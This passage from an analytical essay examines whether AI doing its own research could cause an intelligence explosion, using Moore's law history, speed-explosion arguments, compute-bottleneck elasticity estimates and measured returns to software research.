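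The rest of Jed's estimate is more favorable to Yudkowsky. The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving that process takes many physical experiments that faster computers wouldn't speed up. Jed conservatively assumed that extra computing power would have no effect on process development. If he was right, better computers would greatly speed up circuit design but might do very little for Moore's law in the strict sense.

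Even the gains in circuit design needn't accelerate progress. According to *The Curve of Capability*, designing each generation of computers in a given time takes twice as much computing power as designing the one before. Jed likewise noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

Jed had said that Intel couldn't easily replace fast processors with large numbers of slower ones, because few people can write software that uses them well. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law should then slow down, since single processors had stopped getting faster. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky dated the end of that speed trend to 2004 and reported that transistor density was still on track. Density had therefore kept growing for nine years without faster processors, which suggests that it didn't depend on them very closely. This is only modest evidence,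 because programmers were also getting better at spreading work over many processors.

Tyler thought the exercise measured the wrong thing, because Intel's chips also help people elsewhere who write the software Intel uses and make the other parts of its computers. Changing only the machines on Intel's desks misses these effects, which could be large. The objection seems right, but including them makes the strength of the loop much harder to estimate.

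### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular writer on the future, relies on the trend itself. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of a technology supplies tools for the next, so the technology's power grows exponentially. He extends the curve well past the point where machines match people.

Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer equals one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky describes asking him why the trend would stay the same once minds with a billion times the computing power were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got better at improving them.

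Kurzweil gave this answer on the spot, and Yudkowsky warns against treating it as a settled view. But the idea deserves a reply, because a steady exponential does need some such balance. Yudkowsky replies that transistors shrink because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should shrink them sooner. He argues that if progress is easy enough to explain what human engineers achieved, much faster engineers should produce runaway progress. If it is hard enough to prevent that, human progress should have been slower than exponential, and it wasn't. He adds that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI started doing the research.

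The argument depends on how fast the human effort was growing. Yudkowsky knew that Intel's spending and research hours had grown exponentially, but that computing power had grown faster. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out to him that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it would if its workforce had grown as fast as computing power.

### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) finds that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so this estimate also reflects spending on things like laboratory equipment. An 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 is about 7 percent a year. Density kept growing at about 35 percent a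 year. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by about 7 percent a year, halving every ten years.

Ideas for improving chips got harder to find, but r, the returns to research, was still about 5. r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, and density grew 35% a year while effort grew 7%. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Research effort doubled a little over four times in those 43 years and density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. A fully automated loop accelerates if r is above 1.

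Strictly, r refers to cumulative research effort, but the calculation above uses effort per year. The two grow at the same rate only if research had long been growing by 7 percent a year before 1971, which is doubtful for such a young industry. At the other extreme, if all research before 1971 amounted to a single year's work at the 1971 level, cumulative effort rose about 250-fold by 2014 and r is 2.7, still well above 1.

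The table shows why r matters so much. Each row starts with density growing at 35 percent a year in 1971 and assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Research labour after 1971 | First doubling of density | Second doubling | Density by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 1971 level | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | About 1,000 times higher |
| Grows by 7 percent a year, as it did | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | About 3 million times higher |
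| Grows as fast as density | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | Infinite after 3.6 years |

If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have been doubling only about every eight years by 2014. People who doubt that feedback leads to takeoff can point to this row, because the actual trend stayed steady only while the industry kept adding researchers. Supporters of takeoff can point to the bottom row. If machines running on the chips had done the research, and the industry had kept the same number of chips working on it, the workforce would have grown by 35 percent a year at first, five times the 7 percent that had been enough for steady progress.

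The bottom row has a growth exponent of 1.8, compared with 2 in Yudkowsky's equation for engineers who run on their own chips. He assumed that progress was exponential in the time engineers spent thinking, and didn't count the growth in their numbers. Correcting for that growth changes the exponent only slightly.

Yudkowsky suggested that the real curve may have been so steady because chipmakers chose their research budgets to deliver only the improvement that the market expected. He didn't know how to check this. If he was right, the steadiness came partly from corporate planning, so it is poor evidence that a feedback loop naturally settles into an exponential.

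### What could have stopped the machines

The 3.6 years is only illustrative, because it depends on the values chosen for λ and β. If researchers duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, r is still 5 but the curve takes about seven years to turn vertical. Better computers may also have produced some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers. If each doubling of density made a given staff 15 percent more productive, r for the researchers alone would fall to about 2.5. The loop would still accelerate, because machine labour would still grow faster than the human labour it replaced.

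Factories and physical experiments are a more serious problem. A new factory takes years to build, however many machine researchers there are. The effect on the loop depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. If it can do so fairly easily and r is 5, the loop accelerates even with a fixed stock of equipment, as long as a 1 percent increase in labour raises research capacity by more than 0.2 percent. If thinking cannot replace equipment, the experiments limit the pace, as the waiters did in the restaurant economy.

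Jed's comments suggest that thinking could replace some of it. He guessed that Intel would have adopted much more radical designs if simulated experiments had been easy to run. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a 2008 chip changed state in any clock cycle, so designers had room to get more work out of the same number of transistors. Researchers who couldn't make transistors smaller could still have made chips more useful, and recursive self-improvement depends more on how useful chips are than on how dense they are.

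In the pessimistic scenario of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagines Moore's law ending partly because faster chips no longer accomplish much more than slower ones, so Intel has too little reason to build the next factory. Machine researchers would lower the cost of designing a chip, but someone would still have to pay for the factory.

Moore's law has slowed. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the time between the company's chip generations was closer to two and a half years than two. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because if research effort keeps growing by 7 percent a year, r is still roughly 3.4 when density doubles every three years. It would fall to 1 only if each doubling took about ten years.

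The size of atoms limits how far transistors can shrink. Thorstad says the best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom. If so, shrinking them to the width of a single atom would fit a hundred times as many on a flat chip, or between six and seven more doublings. Even if that were possible, a self-improvement loop that depended only on smaller transistors would soon reach its limit. To continue, it would need stacked transistors, a different kind of chip or better software.

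Yudkowsky also considered a limit that engineers eventually overcome, such as ten years of stagnation before a breakthrough. If the engineers were software and already ran 256 times as fast as people, ten years of their working time would pass in two weeks. This holds only if their instruments speed up too, which Yudkowsky assumed. If the breakthrough required a new factory that took three years to build, the engineers would spend 768 years of their own time waiting for it.

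### AI as a chip designer

AI has begun to do some of this work. For several years Google has used a machine-learning system, now called AlphaChip, to arrange the components of its AI chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini language models, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of a future chip. Google trains Gemini on chips from the same family, so AI was making a small improvement to the hardware used to develop better AI.

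AlphaEvolve's contribution was very small. Google DeepMind noted that ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage of the process, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

Both systems also work on circuit design, where Jed expected computing power to help most. Neither shows that AI can speed up the manufacturing research that determines transistor density. AI could make every chip design better and quicker to finish without shortening the time between new manufacturing processes. If that time became shorter without a matching increase in spending on people and factories, it would be much stronger evidence that machine labour can speed up Moore's law.

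### Whether chips are a fair model for AI

The figure of 5 doesn't apply to other technologies. Bloom and colleagues find that ideas are getting harder to find in every area they study, and chips are an unusually favourable case. Their estimates for the US economy as a whole imply that r is only about a third. Part of the gap comes from the units, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double its value to its owner. For self-improvement, the useful unit is how much research a given computer budget can buy, and transistor density is only a rough guide to that.

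AI software avoids the wait for new factories, but it may need a larger share of each gain in machine labour to turn into extra research capacity. With r at 5, the loop can accelerate even if only a fifth of each gain does so, but it needs two thirds with r at 1.5, which is in the middle of the estimates for AI software that Chan and colleagues use. A shortage of computers for experiments might therefore stop AI software from accelerating, even though a worse shortage would not have stopped chips.

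A chip company could test Yudkowsky's thought experiment by giving some of its research teams ten times as much computing power as others, keeping the number of people the same, and measuring how much sooner they reach their targets. If the extra computing power made little difference, then the feedback from faster chips to chip research was weak, and the steadiness of Moore's law is little evidence about AI that does its own research. If it made a large difference, the steadiness is good evidence for the sceptics, because the growing difficulty of chip research would have offset strong feedback for decades.

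That experiment would still use human researchers. A closer test will come if AI takes over most of the research at chip companies while their spending on laboratories and factories grows no faster than before. If chips still improve only at the old rate, a shortage of researchers was not limiting progress.

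## Whether faster thinking would mean faster research

A computer might one day run a mind like ours 1,000 times as fast as a brain does. That mind would experience 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. It isn't obvious why this should help. Human engineers worked for about two years on each doubling of chip density, and speed alone gives no reason to think a machine would need less thought than they did.

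A machine may well need as much thought as people do to make the same advance. But a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human one gets through two years of thinking in under 18 hours, so the machine could make the advance far sooner. It would still have to wait for its experiments, like the software engineers who needed a new chip factory.

### Four advantages

An AI researcher might think faster than a human one, work as many copies, think better, or change its own design.

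A faster mind does more years of thinking in each calendar year. Running 1,000 copies of a mind at human speed also produces 1,000 years of thinking per year, but this is less useful than running one mind 1,000 times as fast. If a proof has 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, the faster mind finishes it 1,000 times sooner, while 1,000 copies finish it no sooner than one. Copies may also duplicate each other's work. *New report*, a summary of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, mentions Garry Kasparov's chess victory over "The World" when discussing how inefficiently human problem-solving scales with the number of people.

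Neither speed nor copying makes a year of thinking worth more. Better thinking would. Standard growth models assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this with an example. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which the paper's author, Karthik Tadepalli, finds implausible. If he is right, a machine that thought better than Radford could do things in a year that no number of students could. (Speed might help the students more than numbers would, because a student who thinks 1,000 times as fast also has 1,000 times as long to learn.)

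Solomonoff (1985) argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that one large machine should think better than many small ones. People share ideas mostly by talking, which conveys very little, and they have poor access to concepts that others can't put into words. The parts of a large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science, though he had no measurements to support this.

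Yudkowsky stresses that an AI that can change its own design can improve the mind that does the research, so its next round of thinking is better or faster. Solomonoff pointed out that one machine can also quickly copy the contents of its memory to another, so the second needs very little training.

How far an AI could get this way depends on what it can change. Ord considers an AI that keeps redesigning its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. He expects some improvement but thinks the process is very unlikely to take off if the model itself stays the same.

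The claim that AI would make more progress per year of its own thinking depends on better minds, whether they come from redesign or elsewhere. Nobody has a good measure of how much more research a better mind gets done. The argument from speed doesn't need such a measure, so its consequences are easier to calculate.

### Doublings that add up to four years

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a short calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed doubles for every two subjective years of work. Once AI systems as capable as people do that work, the next doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now run on computers that are twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, and the following ones take six months, three months and so on. The terms

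2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

These machines are no better at research than people. Their speed doubles every two years of their own subjective time, indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth. In calendar time the growth looks like a runaway because each doubling halves the time a subjective year takes. If the machines could use every small gain in speed immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling, their speed would go to infinity after 2.9 calendar years.

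Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. In principle, machines could keep doubling in speed without thinking any better, or become more intelligent without running any faster. He then combines the two by imagining that each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each generation takes half as long as the last, so the total time approaches four years. After ten generations, the machines are about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent, and a day and a half of the four years remains. But the extra intelligence doesn't speed up the process in this example, since the more intelligent machines still need two subjective years for each generation.

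Chalmers accepts that physical laws would stop the process before it reached infinity. He notes that Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends. Chalmers himself thought in 2010 that the main obstacle to human-level AI was software.

Both Chalmers and Ord trace the speed argument to Solomonoff's 1985 article, but Solomonoff's own calculation was different. His machines don't get faster. They get cheaper, so the same spending buys more of them. He wrote

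dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The constant A is 0.1733, which makes computing costs halve every four years if the community stays at its original size.

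If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones. Solomonoff calculated that the community and its computing power would then reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes late, when machines are very cheap. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

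Both calculations assume that ideas do not get harder to find and that researchers do not duplicate each other's work. Yudkowsky's researchers need two subjective years for every doubling, no matter how much progress they have already made. For each doubling, Solomonoff's need as much work as a community of the original size does in four years.

For chips, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would make little difference. If r is 5, as the history of transistor density suggests, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes about 15 percent more research than the last. The doublings in Yudkowsky's series would then take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of 4. If r were 1, every doubling would take 2 years.

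### A slow world for a fast mind

Neither calculation includes time spent waiting, which limits the speedup in the same way as Thorstad's bottlenecks. Suppose a person spends ten months on a project, eight thinking and two waiting for experiments. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast does the thinking in about six hours but still has to wait two months, so the project takes roughly a fifth as long.

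Those two months last 167 years in the fast mind's subjective time. A person finished the same project in ten months, so the fast mind makes about 1/200 as much progress per subjective year.

The table gives the same calculation for other shares of waiting.

| Share of a human project spent waiting | Research speedup if thought is 10 times as fast | Research speedup if thought is 1,000 times as fast | Progress per subjective year at 1,000 times, compared with a person |
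|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1/500 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1/201 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 1/51 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 1/11 |

Labour uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what human researchers get done, can therefore be large while research as a whole speeds up much less. The table also shows why a modest speedup may look more promising than it is. When a fifth of research time is spent waiting, thinking ten times as fast already gives most of the benefit that any speed could give.

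Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity after four years, but it would never do so if every doubling included a fixed wait. Suppose waiting takes up 20 percent of the first two-year doubling, or 0.4 years, and never gets shorter. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.4 years each. After four years, computers are only eight times as fast as at the start. Growth then becomes nearly exponential, with a doubling about every five months, which is still five times the human pace. After ten years there have been 17 doublings, compared with five if people had done the work.

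A machine needn't sit idle for 167 years, because its owners could pause it or it could work on other projects. If it ran 1,000 projects at once, each would still take two months, but 1,000 results would arrive together.

That only works if the equipment can run 1,000 sets of experiments at once. Research speed is limited both by how long each experiment takes and by how many experiments the equipment can run. The length of an experiment matters most when each result determines what to try next, because a chain of 20 month-long experiments takes 20 months however many other chains run beside it. For AI research, the equipment is mostly computers, and companies don't have enough of them. In ten of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described a trade-off between using computers for internal research and using them to serve customers. One thought $100,000 of computing power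 might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

AI systems that do research would worsen the shortage of computing power in one respect, because they would run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

### Trading thought for computing power

Researchers might be able to make up for some of the shortage of computing power by thinking harder. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra computing power. Between zero and 1, extra thinking can help, but only up to a limit. Above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for almost any shortage of computing power.

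The table shows how much research capacity grows if a company adds researchers but keeps the same computers for experiments. It uses the standard equation for substituting one input for another, and assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
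| 0.89 | 2.9 | 16 | 76 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 |

The row for 0.5 follows the same formula as a project that spends half its time waiting. From that row down, the results differ by less than a factor of three with ten times the researchers, but by a factor of more than 100,000 with a million times as many. Experience with modest increases in staff is therefore a poor guide to what a huge number of AI researchers could do, unless somebody has measured the elasticity precisely.

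*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what the elasticity would mean for self-improvement if AI could completely replace human researchers while the number of computers stayed the same.

- If the elasticity is above 1, a shortage of computers doesn't change the condition for takeoff, which is still that r exceeds 1.
- If it is exactly 1, only part of each increase in labour turns into research capacity, so r times labour's share has to exceed 1.
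- If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. The loop can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. A fixed team of human researchers would then accelerate as well. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

An elasticity below 1 can still allow a large burst. At 0.89, multiplying the number of researchers by a million would multiply research capacity by 76. The later fall in the long-run growth rate would probably matter little to people living through that increase.

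### What company spending suggests

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the cost of employees relative to computing power. If computing gets 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and companies use 2 percent more of it per employee, the elasticity is 2. The method assumes companies choose the cheapest mix of people and computers for the research they want done.

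On this measure, the estimated elasticity was 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had increased their use of it by more than they would have if it were hard to substitute for staff. If this estimate is right, a shortage of computers wouldn't prevent an explosion.

But a fixed amount of computing power provides less information about large models than about small ones. Researchers who work on a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power may need experiments that are 1,000 times as large. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input to research is the number of experiments near the size of the company's biggest models. The cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies were spending a larger share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without the experiments.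 Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of -0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions about takeoff, depending on whether researchers just need computing power or need experiments that grow along with the largest models. Better algorithms wouldn't relieve a shortage of such experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make experiments and full-sized training runs more effective by the same factor, so the number of experiments the company can run relative to its biggest models stays the same.

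The data are not good enough to choose between the estimates. Whitfill and Wu had to infer many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. Their only source on computing power used in research was a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

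That assumption damages the second estimate most. If research always gets a third as much computing power as training, the number of full-sized experiments a company can afford never changes, although the calculation is supposed to show how companies respond when those experiments become more or less expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of their equation, in what they want to explain and in the explanation. This alone can produce a very close fit, so it isn't impressive that the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation. With noisy data, having the same quantity on both sides can also pull the estimated elasticity towards zero.

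The higher estimate also has weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu say their checks all gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing power in a different way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49, with too much uncertainty to rule out a value below 1. Companies may also have bought more computers because they believed larger models would be better, whatever computers cost relative to staff. In that case, their purchases are weak evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments.

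I would put little weight on either number, but they are useful because they show that two people can look at the same companies and reasonably disagree about whether extra thinking would be wasted. Many other calculations don't help with this point, including Tadepalli's, which counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments need.

### Getting more from each experiment

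People who expect a fast takeoff mainly reply that researchers could make up for the shortage of experiments by running smaller ones, choosing them better, or replacing some of them with simulation.

The case for smaller experiments is the strongest, since they already predict some large-scale results. A company with a third as much computing power for research as for training can't do even one extra full-sized run. It could instead run about 333 trials at a thousandth of full size, which would help if trials that small are informative enough.

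Yet a one-time gain of this kind doesn't remove the limit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from trials at a thousandth of full size multiplies the number of useful experiments by 1,000, but it doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The trials would have to keep shrinking as the number of AI researchers grew. If that number doubled ten times while the computers stayed the same, trials would have to shrink roughly another thousandfold, to about a millionth of full size, to give each researcher as many experiments as before. AI systems might learn to predict how large models will behave from such tiny ones, but nobody knows whether this is possible.

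Some methods are also hard to judge from small trials. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms that suit a model the size of GPT-2 might be bad for one the size of GPT-4. Conversely, a method might save nothing in a small model but halve the cost of a very large one, and researchers who relied only on small trials would discard it.

If many valuable methods are like this, a shortage of computers would slow progress by making the methods harder to discover and by preventing researchers from building the larger models that benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of computing power for training as a separate possible bottleneck, citing 2025 work by Gundlach and colleagues, and say that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. They treat it as an open question whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would also be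 a bottleneck, citing Whitfill and Wu and a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill. It would be if experiments and AI capabilities are strong complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other.

Choosing experiments better could help a lot at first. If researchers now learn nothing from nine out of ten experiments, an AI with perfect judgement could learn ten times as much from the same computers. After that, it would have no wasted experiments left to avoid, but it might design experiments that answer several questions at once or find arguments that make some experiments unnecessary. It's hard to say where those gains would end. Better thinking also has a clear advantage over faster thinking here. A mediocre researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast can propose 1,000 times as many experiments, but somebody still has to pick the few that the computers can run.

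Simulation is more promising for chips than for AI, because AI experiments already run on computers. Simulating a training run exactly means doing the same computation as the run itself. Researchers can save computation only by using a shortcut, such as small trials, to predict the result.

AI could also shorten the experiments themselves. Whitfill and Wu cite improvements by AlphaEvolve that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent, which would save one day on a 100-day training run. It would take 69 improvements of that size to halve the time. If AI researchers could find them quickly, the waiting time in the earlier example would shrink, and research could speed up by more than five times. But companies have often used savings in computing power to train larger models, in which case the wait may not get shorter.

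### An experiment that could decide

Company accounts are unlikely to settle this, because staff, computing power and the size of models have all grown together. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised controlled trials instead. The basic idea is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and measure each team's progress.

If the researchers were AI agents, such a trial could vary the amount of labour much more than a company could by hiring people. One group of teams would keep its present agents and computing power. A second would get ten times as many agents but the same computing power for experiments. A third would get ten times as many agents and ten times the computing power. All the teams would try to reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, and the organisers would test the winning methods on much larger models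 to see whether the gains held.

The teams with ten times as much of everything are there to measure duplicated effort. If they make four times as much progress as the ordinary teams, λ is about 0.6. The teams with only extra agents should then make about 2.5 times as much progress as the ordinary teams if the elasticity is 2.58, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5. Without this comparison, a small gain from extra agents could mean either that they lacked computers or that they duplicated each other's work.

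The organisers should then repeat the trial with 100 times as many agents. Going from ten to 100 times the labour would raise research capacity from 1.8 to only 2.0 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.5, but from 4.6 to 35 times if it is 2.58.

A separate trial could run the same agents at different speeds while keeping the length of their experiments fixed. It would show how much progress the agents made per hour of their own time, and therefore how quickly waiting for experiments reduced the benefit of faster thinking. Agents with better judgement might need fewer experiments, so the result could change with each generation of models and researchers would have to repeat the trial.

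## Whether AI research repays its own effort

Suppose AI systems did all AI research and never ran short of computers for experiments. Suppose also that research labour equalled computing power times efficiency (L = CA), and that the number of computers was fixed. Progress would then speed up only if r, the returns to research, was above 1.

Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. At r = 0.7 it takes 2.7 times as much, so the doubled workforce needs longer to finish it. At r = 1.4 it takes only 1.6 times as much, so the doubled workforce finishes sooner.

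The table follows both cases, assuming that the first doubling takes a month and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts the doubling time at roughly a month or two when AI takes over the research, compared with about six months under human researchers.

| Doubling | Researchers (first = 1) | Research needed, r = 0.7 (first = 1) | Months taken, r = 0.7 | Research needed, r = 1.4 (first = 1) | Months taken, r = 1.4 |
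|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| 3rd | 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 5th | 16 | 53 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 0.45 |
| 10th | 512 | 7,400 | 14 | 86 | 0.17 |

With r = 1.4, ten doublings take less than five months, compared with five years at the six-month pace, and the curve turns vertical after 5.6 months. With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the first five doublings take only ten months instead of two and a half years. So even a loop that slows down could cause a good deal of upheaval if AI made research much faster to begin with. Duplicated effort makes both cases less extreme. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 9 percent less time than the last when r is 1.4, and 16 percent more when r is 0.7.

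The handover from human to AI labour could also be gradual. Ord notes that Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) model AI's share of the labour as growing as AI becomes more efficient. Some of the easier improvements would then be made before AI did all the work, and the jump from six months to one month would be spread over the transition.

### Estimates from past software

Researchers can estimate r for software from past records, as they can for chips, where r was about 5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* argues that software is the closest stand-in for AI research.

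Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made such estimates in 2024 for several kinds of software. Forethought reports their central values as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reducing the data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Image recognition is probably the most relevant to today's AI, and its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either fizzle out or accelerate.

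Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with a lot of caution. One reason for caution is that the 28 percent figure is a median, and nearly half of the kinds of algorithm in the underlying study hardly improved at all. A slightly different selection of algorithms could have put the median near zero.

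Their best guess for AI is that r lies between 1 and 4. They reach this range by raising the measured values, because improvements in training multiply with later improvements, such as better prompting and tools, and because AI has gained new abilities as well as efficiency. They think each of these could as much as double r. Both adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements, and the upper part of the range depends more on them than on the image-recognition data.

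The later estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, have 90 percent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Ho and Whitfill begin their article by saying that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, which is notable because Ho has worked on both sets of estimates.

### Counting the effort

Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of different people who published papers in a field. They may leave out people whose ideas the field borrowed if they define it too narrowly, or include people who contributed nothing if they define it too broadly. Such errors change r only if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed, which may well have happened in a field as fashionable as AI.

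Counting the inputs at leading companies gives a much less favourable estimate. An automated summary posted with a copy of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts yearly growth at about 2.3-fold for labour, 3.7-fold for computing power and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, total effort grew a little over threefold a year and r is just under 1. But in a software loop, computing power stays fixed and only labour, the remaining third, can grow, which cuts the effective return to about 0.3.

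The difference between 1.2–1.9 and 0.3 comes largely from what counts as research effort, and the records that could settle this are poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies use a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Josh You that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Josh You counted any training that didn't directly shape a released model as an experiment, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but their ratios of research to training computing differ by a factor of 27.

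Another problem is that most estimates of r for AI use the cost of *training* a model, whereas L = CA requires the cost of *running* an AI researcher. A company can turn cheaper training into a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers the more capable model is worth.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually infer it from the improvement in AI that growing computing power can't explain. The simplest model treats an AI's ability as the quality of its algorithms multiplied by the computing power used to train it, so dividing ability by computing power gives the quality of the algorithms.

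Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when the computers are big enough to use them:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training computing power, and min(A, T) means whichever is smaller. Suppose both are 100, so ability is 10,000. If both grow tenfold, ability rises to a million, as in the simple version. But if A grows tenfold while T stays at 100, ability stays at 10,000. Records from years when both A and T were growing can't distinguish the two equations, though only the simple one allows a software explosion.

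The real world is presumably somewhere in between. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If future progress is at the slower rate, past estimates of r are much too high for a loop with a fixed stock of computers.

On the other hand, companies that expect bigger computers every year have little reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of small ones. AI researchers with fixed computing power would have a strong reason to look for them. Whether they would find as much is an open question, and past data can't settle it because companies have not had to work with fixed computing power.

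### A loop with people still in it

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research alone. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or computers. Their condition also applies while people do part of the research, so it can be compared with what is happening now.

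One model divides the feedback into links and measures each as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which raises research effort, which in turn produces more improvements in algorithms. Multiplying these elasticities gives the strength of the loop. A second, direct loop runs from existing algorithms to the discovery of new ones, with a strength of 1−β. Progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

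Say λ and β are both 0.5, which makes r equal to 1. The direct loop then has a strength of 0.5. If 1 percent better algorithms raise research effort by 0.6 percent, the strength of the loop through AI is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total is 0.8, so progress slows, and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If 1 percent better algorithms raised research effort by 1.2 percent, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

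With full automation, research effort rises by the full 1 percent, and progress again accelerates if r exceeds 1. Research effort may rise by less while people are still involved, which can keep progress from accelerating even when r is above 1.

### Where 15 percent and 9 percent come from

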